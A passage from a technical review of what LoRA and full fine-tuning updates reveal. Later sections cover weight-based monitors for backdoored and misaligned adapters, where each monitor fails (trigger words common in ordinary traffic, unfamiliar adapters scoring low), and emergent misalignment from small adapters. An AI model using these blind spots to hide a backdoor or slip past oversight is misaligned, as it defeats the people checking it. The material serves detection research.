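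Intruders also can't explain why full fine-tuning forgets more, because fully fine-tuned models have almost none. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend choosing the model with fewer intruders when two models score equally on the new task. That advice makes sense for two LoRA models, but using it to choose between a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one would often favor the model that had forgotten more.

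*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still lost a substantial part of the model's original performance. Adding a penalty for changing the weights, larger for those the old abilities were estimated to depend on more, reduced the loss by roughly four percentage points, though stronger penalties slowed learning of the new task.

The advantage disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As more tasks were added, performance on the earlier ones fell faster with LoRA at every rank than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task added intruders to the LoRA-tuned matrices, while the fully fine-tuned matrices kept most of their pretrained structure. Shuttleworth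 and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them into one model.

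## What does a low-rank change reveal about what training added?

Shrinking a single intruder direction can undo part of the forgetting that LoRA causes, so individual directions of a weight change can have identifiable effects. The rank of ΔW and the shape of its spectrum reveal little about what training added to the pretrained matrix W0, although researchers often use them for this purpose. They also use the strongest directions of ΔW, which reveal more, but only when considered together with the model they belong to.

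### An unchanged rank and superficial post-training

Post-training uses supervised and reinforcement learning to turn a pretrained base model into an instruct model, which answers requests. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mostly teaches it what format to answer in.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, compared the entropy effective rank of the weight matrices W in base and instruct versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using three layers of each, and found that it hardly changed. For example, one attention key matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They concluded that post-training is superficial, and inferred that it also largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights.

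Effective rank depends only on the singular values, so the inference about subspaces doesn't follow from it. Shuffling the rows of a weight matrix leaves every singular value unchanged but sends the layer's outputs to the wrong units.

Altaf tested the conclusion about superficiality by replacing the real ΔW of each matrix with Gaussian noise of the same energy, for seven pairs of base and instruct models. Both the real and the random updates changed the effective rank of W by at most 0.5%. Altaf then tested how the random updates affected one of the models, Qwen3-0.6B, on the school maths problems of GSM8K.

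| Weights | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | |
| Base + Gaussian update (two draws) | 4.1%, 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base + real singular values, random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Base + real update (the instruct model) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct model + Gaussian update | 11.9% | |

An update with the real update's singular values but random directions has the same rank as the real one by every spectral measure, including stable rank. Yet the random version ruins the model, while the real update produces a working assistant.

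Across the seven pairs, the real update changed the effective rank of W 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random one did, so it does have structure, but seeing it requires the random comparison. Qi and colleagues found the stable rank of W just as uninformative. In one training sequence, it had fallen by 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and was still down by 0.60 after reinforcement learning. Pretrained matrices in that study typically had stable ranks between 109 and 184.

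The damage from a random weight change may depend more on its size than on its rank. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024), the loss rose abruptly once random changes to the weights passed a certain size, regardless of their rank.

Altaf claims only that an unchanged effective rank can't settle whether post-training is deep. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead measures how much information, in bits, a program must add to a model to reach a given score. Post-training raised the maths score of the SmolLM3 model from 58.4% to 82.8% and its instruction-following score from 49.6% to 70.5%. It also sharply reduced the information needed for strong performance. Beyond about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, larger programs barely helped the post-trained models.

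By this measure, post-training can be superficial, in that it brings out what pretraining taught, and still make a large practical difference. Some of the gain may simply come from the training examples for both tests that were in the post-training data.

### Does the weak part of an update matter?

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to build an editing method, Timber. Instruct models tend to do better than base models on a first attempt but worse when given many attempts, because post-training makes their answers less varied. Timber therefore moves the instruct model slightly back towards the base model. It leaves the strongest directions of ΔW unchanged, with their number set by the effective rank of ΔW, and multiplies the rest by a factor λ (recommended value 0.2).

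The average score on five tests rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points in the seven models they edited. These gains are fragile. For three of the four Qwen models, most of the gain came from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 difficult science questions. Wu and colleagues chose λ for each model on a separate maths contest, but in every model the chosen value was also the best of the three candidates on the five reported tests. The choice of λ may therefore account for part of the gain, although λ = 0.2 also gave a small gain in all seven models.

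In Altaf's repeat on Qwen3-0.6B, the edit kept 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy, so it changed only about 1% of the update. The cutoff is this high because the entropy effective rank of a real update is close to that of noise. Altaf compared Timber with two larger edits, one that halved everything below a stable-rank cutoff and one that shrank the whole update evenly to the same size. The table shows the results on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.

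| Edit of the update | One attempt | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | 63.1% | 85.9% |
| Directions below the stable-rank cutoff halved | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole update multiplied by about 0.75 | 65.8% | 87.8% |

Timber had no measurable effect, while shrinking every direction evenly gave the largest gain. Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of five points for this model on GPQA-Diamond, but Altaf found less than one point, with a margin of error of about three. Altaf used different prompts and shorter answers, so this is not an exact replication.

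Shrinking the whole update by the same factor is not a general improvement either. On GPQA-Diamond it lowered single-attempt accuracy by 3.1 points, though the interval just included zero, and raised the chance of at least one right answer in four by 7.5 points. Wu and colleagues had tried it on Llama-3.2-1B, where a factor of 0.95 helped slightly and smaller factors quickly made the model worse. The best size for an update seems to depend on the model and the test, and Altaf detected no added benefit from the choice of directions.

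### The same change on a different start

A weight change has an effect only through the rest of the network. For one input, the first-order change in the loss from adding ΔW is

δᵀΔWx = Σₖ σₖ(δ·uₖ)(vₖ·x),

where x is the activation that reaches the layer and δ is the backward error vector. The change supplies σₖ, uₖ and vₖ, but x and δ depend on the starting weights in all layers. A direction with a large singular value does nothing if the activations are perpendicular to vₖ or if the later layers ignore uₖ.

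Even two starting networks that compute the same function can need different changes. Suppose a linear network has two hidden units and output weights (1, −1). Adding uvᵀ to the first layer, with u = (1, 0), adds vᵀx to the output. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the original function unchanged but makes the output weights (−1, 1), so adding the same uvᵀ now subtracts vᵀx. We therefore can't determine from ΔW without W0 whether the change raises or lowers the output.

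For this reason, the recurrent networks of Schuessler and colleagues lost much of what they had learned when their random W0 was shuffled. A similar test on a language model replaces the update ΔW with one that has the same singular values but random directions, which breaks its fit to W0. Unlike shuffling W0, this also breaks the match between the changes in different layers.

ΔW can also become more aligned with W0 during training. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* found that adapters of rank 8 and 32 increasingly aligned with the dominant singular direction of the pretrained value matrices. This direction comes from pretraining, so its prominence in ΔW need not reflect anything specific to the new task.

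Some changes do transfer, however. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites a 2025 result by Cao and colleagues, in which adding the change from instruction tuning to another model of the same architecture made that model behave similarly to the tuned one. This is plausible if both models descend from the same pretrained weights, because their hidden units then still have roughly the same roles. By the formula above, the transfer should fail between two models that share an architecture but began from different random weights.

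### Data changes the directions more than the shape

In Altaf's controlled runs, the weight updates from training on instruction data, Wikipedia and code had similar shapes but different directions. In the model SmolLM2, the 16 strongest output directions overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51 between two runs on the same kind of data, but by only 0.12 to 0.13 between runs on different kinds. Random subspaces overlap by 0.02 to 0.04. So the directions contain information about the training data that a measure of rank leaves out.

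Even a measure of direction can miss what a model learned if it ignores sign. The subspace overlap between Altaf's preference update and a control trained with half the preference pairs swapped was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two runs on real labels. Swapping a pair reverses its contribution to the gradient, but an update and its negative have identical singular subspaces, so the overlap can't distinguish them. Cosine similarity, which keeps the sign, was only about half as large between the first real run and the control as between the two real runs, even though the control used the same pairs as the first run.

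### Can a classifier tell what an adapter was trained for?

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, reports near-perfect identification of training objectives from weights alone. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, most of them by training at rank 8 on the query and value matrices. The main groups were:

- ten "healthy" adapters, trained by SFT on responses that people had preferred;
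- eight trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) to prefer harmful responses;
- six trained by DPO to prefer unhelpful responses;
- ten made without training, by writing a direction computed from the model's activations into the adapter.

For each matrix, Paul computed the size of the update, several measures of its shape, and the cosine between its strongest directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression on these features separated every pair of groups with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so random guessing gives 0.5.

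The comparison between healthy and drifted adapters is confounded by training method. All the healthy adapters came from SFT and the trained drifted ones from DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise DPO rather than drift. The comparison had no DPO group with ordinary preferences, which would have tested this. This matters because DPO produced more concentrated updates than SFT in Altaf's work, even when half of the preferences were swapped.

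The comparison between the two DPO groups avoids this confound, but its test set contained only five adapters. An AUC of 1.00 means the classifier ordered all six pairs correctly, which a random ranking would do one time in ten. Within each group, the adapters differed mainly in the number of training steps. All used 200 examples and the same random seed, so adapters in the same group probably saw the same examples, and the classifier could have learned to recognise those examples instead of the objective.

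The classifier relied mainly on direction features, whose average coefficient was ten times that of the shape features and thirty times that of the size features. In a pilot, the overall size, effective rank and stable rank of the DPO updates were within 4% of the healthy average after 600 steps, when behaviour had diverged most. But in a preliminary test on only six adapters, shape features separated the two DPO objectives perfectly.

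The link to harmful behaviour is also weaker than the title suggests. Adapters trained to prefer harmful responses complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for healthy adapters. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, but this mostly reflects the gap between the healthy group and the others. Adapters trained to be unhelpful also had drift scores near the maximum, yet complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests. Among the adapters trained to prefer harmful responses, compliance rose with the number of training steps, and the size of ΔW alone predicted it almost perfectly.

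When Paul trained the classifier only on SFT and DPO adapters, it rated every untrained adapter as less drifted than every DPO adapter, although the untrained adapters had left the model unable to produce coherent text. A monitor built this way can therefore recognise the kinds of change it was trained on, but a low score does not show that an unfamiliar adapter is safe.

### Reading the strongest directions against activations

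Zhong and Raghunathan's method flags inputs without training a classifier. They took the matrices that write each attention and feed-forward block's output into the model's main stream of activations, subtracted W0, and kept the 20 strongest output directions uₖ of each ΔW, which gives 40 directions per layer. As the model runs, the method measures the cosine between the activations and each direction and records the lowest and highest values seen so far. It flags any input whose cosine with a direction falls outside that direction's recorded range.

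If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance that it raises a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs. The bound holds only while the mix of ordinary inputs stays the same.

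They tested the method on models with backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They also tested it on models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a topic. The table shows how often the method flagged inputs that contained a trigger or concerned an unlearned topic.

| What fine-tuning added | Training method | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, four trigger types | LoRA | 100% |
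| Backdoor, several alternative triggers | LoRA | 66.7% |
| Backdoor, two trigger types | Full fine-tuning | 100% |
| Backdoor, several alternative triggers | Full fine-tuning | 93.3% |
| Backdoor | Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | Full fine-tuning | 91.0% |
| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge | Redirected activations | 36.2% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | Redirected activations | 95.4% |

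The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic was between 0.2% and 1.8%. Zhong and Raghunathan think the method missed a third of the cases in one LoRA model because two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. The method did much better in a rerun with other trigger words. They did not give a comparable explanation for the 36.2% figure.

These results are good evidence that the strong directions of ΔW can reveal what fine-tuning added, even after full fine-tuning, where the update as a whole has high energy rank. But the strongest direction is not always the informative one. In one backdoored model, the direction that cleanly separated inputs with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Subtracting W0 also mattered, because detection using the fine-tuned matrices W directly was perfect for some models and nearly random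 for others.

Finding an unknown behaviour is harder than flagging a known one. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruct models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model summarised the conversations with the most extreme cosines. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, OLMo had one and Llama had two. Given prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

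The count correctly singled out Qwen, but it put OLMo and Llama in the wrong order. Political content made up 2% to 4% of a sample of OLMo's post-training data, but none of OLMo's directions had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that data can be present in training without changing behaviour much, so they recommend checking any finding against behaviour. The method also can't find a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the conversations.

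### Rank-one adapters as a measuring device

A rank-one adapter has a single input direction to inspect in each matrix. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025, *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*) trained one for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and compared it with full fine-tuning on the same data.

| Test | Before training | Rank-one LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
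|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The shares are uncertain because the tests are small. On GPQA-Diamond the two methods differ by two questions out of 198, and the difference in their AIME scores is equivalent to three problems out of 30.

The adapter covers seven matrices in each of 64 layers. In each matrix, its effect on a token depends on one number, the projection of the activation onto the input direction, so the adapter produces 448 readings per token. Ward and colleagues had a language model look at the passages where each reading was largest and describe what they had in common. It judged 22% of the readings to have one clear meaning, roughly the same rate as for ordinary neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. The readings responded to mathematical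 symbols and words that mark reasoning steps more often than those neurons did. One responded consistently to the word "Wait".

These descriptions show when a direction is active, but not what it causes. Ward and colleagues pushed activations along the adapter's directions and saw a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model tended to keep backtracking. They call these results inconclusive. Removing whole groups of adapter components had clearer effects. Without the feed-forward components, the model did poorly on all three tests, and on one it did worse than before training. Without the attention components, it still beat the original model.

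The experiment shows that one direction per matrix can produce most of the reasoning gain in this model. Full fine-tuning may have used different directions. The adapter's small size also doesn't measure how much the model learned, since much of the ability may already have been in W0.

### Small adapters and broad misalignment

Small adapters can also have broad effects. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* tested adapters of rank 4 and 32 in a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, trying four layers spaced through the network. Adapting a single layer was enough to produce the effect, which was strongest at two of the four layers.

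A change to one layer out of 64 can hardly contain a detailed description of bad behaviour in many settings. It more likely shifts the model towards behaviour that the pretrained weights can already produce. This would fit the dependence of ΔW on W0, but the experiment does not test it directly.

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that the low-rank constraint itself contributes to the misalignment. A low-rank adapter may learn one broad change in the model's character more easily than a specific skill. If so, LoRA could pose risks that ordinary fine-tuning does not.

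On a simple reading of this hypothesis, misalignment should fall as rank rises. But in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval found that it rose steadily with rank when they trained Gemma3-4B, a model that handles images and text, on narrow sets of harmful data. This result doesn't strictly contradict the hypothesis, since a higher rank may also let the adapter learn more of the harmful data, and the rank that matters may depend on how hard the narrow task is.

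Gulati and Raval also found that a rank-128 adapter scored 41.2 for misalignment in text-only tests and 70.7 in tests that included images. Both tests used the same weights, so the adapter's rank and shape alone can't explain the difference.

### Reverting the noise-like part

If an update consisted of a few useful directions plus training noise, removing the noise should restore abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. Abro and Tahir tested this with their repair method, which deletes the directions of ΔW below a noise threshold. It removes many more directions than Timber does. On a square matrix of pure noise, Timber would keep about 80% of the directions and their method almost none.

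Of their 14 fully fine-tuned models, 13 had lost at least three points on one or more of nine other tests. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1% accuracy on GSM8K. Fine-tuning had also improved many scores outside the target task, so a good repair has to recover the losses and keep those gains. They compared their method with interpolation, which moves all weights part of the way back to W0, and with rank-16 LoRA training.

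| Method | Losses recovered | Side gains kept | Target-task score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like directions removed | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Interpolation | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| Rank-16 LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |

Interpolation recovered almost as much of the losses as the spectral method, and slightly more of the GSM8K collapse (92% against 88%). But the spectral method kept 80% of the largest side gains, while interpolation kept 55%. This difference is better evidence than the recovered losses that strong directions hold the useful part of an update, because any move back towards W0 would recover losses.

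The advantage also depended on the model. On a score that balances the target task against the other tests, the spectral method scored higher on six of the seven tasks for Qwen, but interpolation scored higher on four of the seven for Llama-3.2-3B. Altaf compared the stable-rank edit with even shrinking using edits of the same size. Matching sizes here too would separate the benefit of choosing directions from the benefit of making the update smaller.

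The method kept only 66% of the side gains of three to ten points, which is further evidence that the weak directions are not just noise.

Abro and Tahir also found that the repair restored some safety behaviour without using any safety data. Llama refused 88.0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on a commonsense task, 75.5% afterwards and 84.0% after the repair. Fine-tuning Qwen on a question-answering task raised its refusals of harmless requests from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered them to 4.0%. They take both recoveries as a sign that the damage came from the noise-like part. Moving every weight partway back to W0 would probably have a similar effect, but they do not report safety results for this interpolation.
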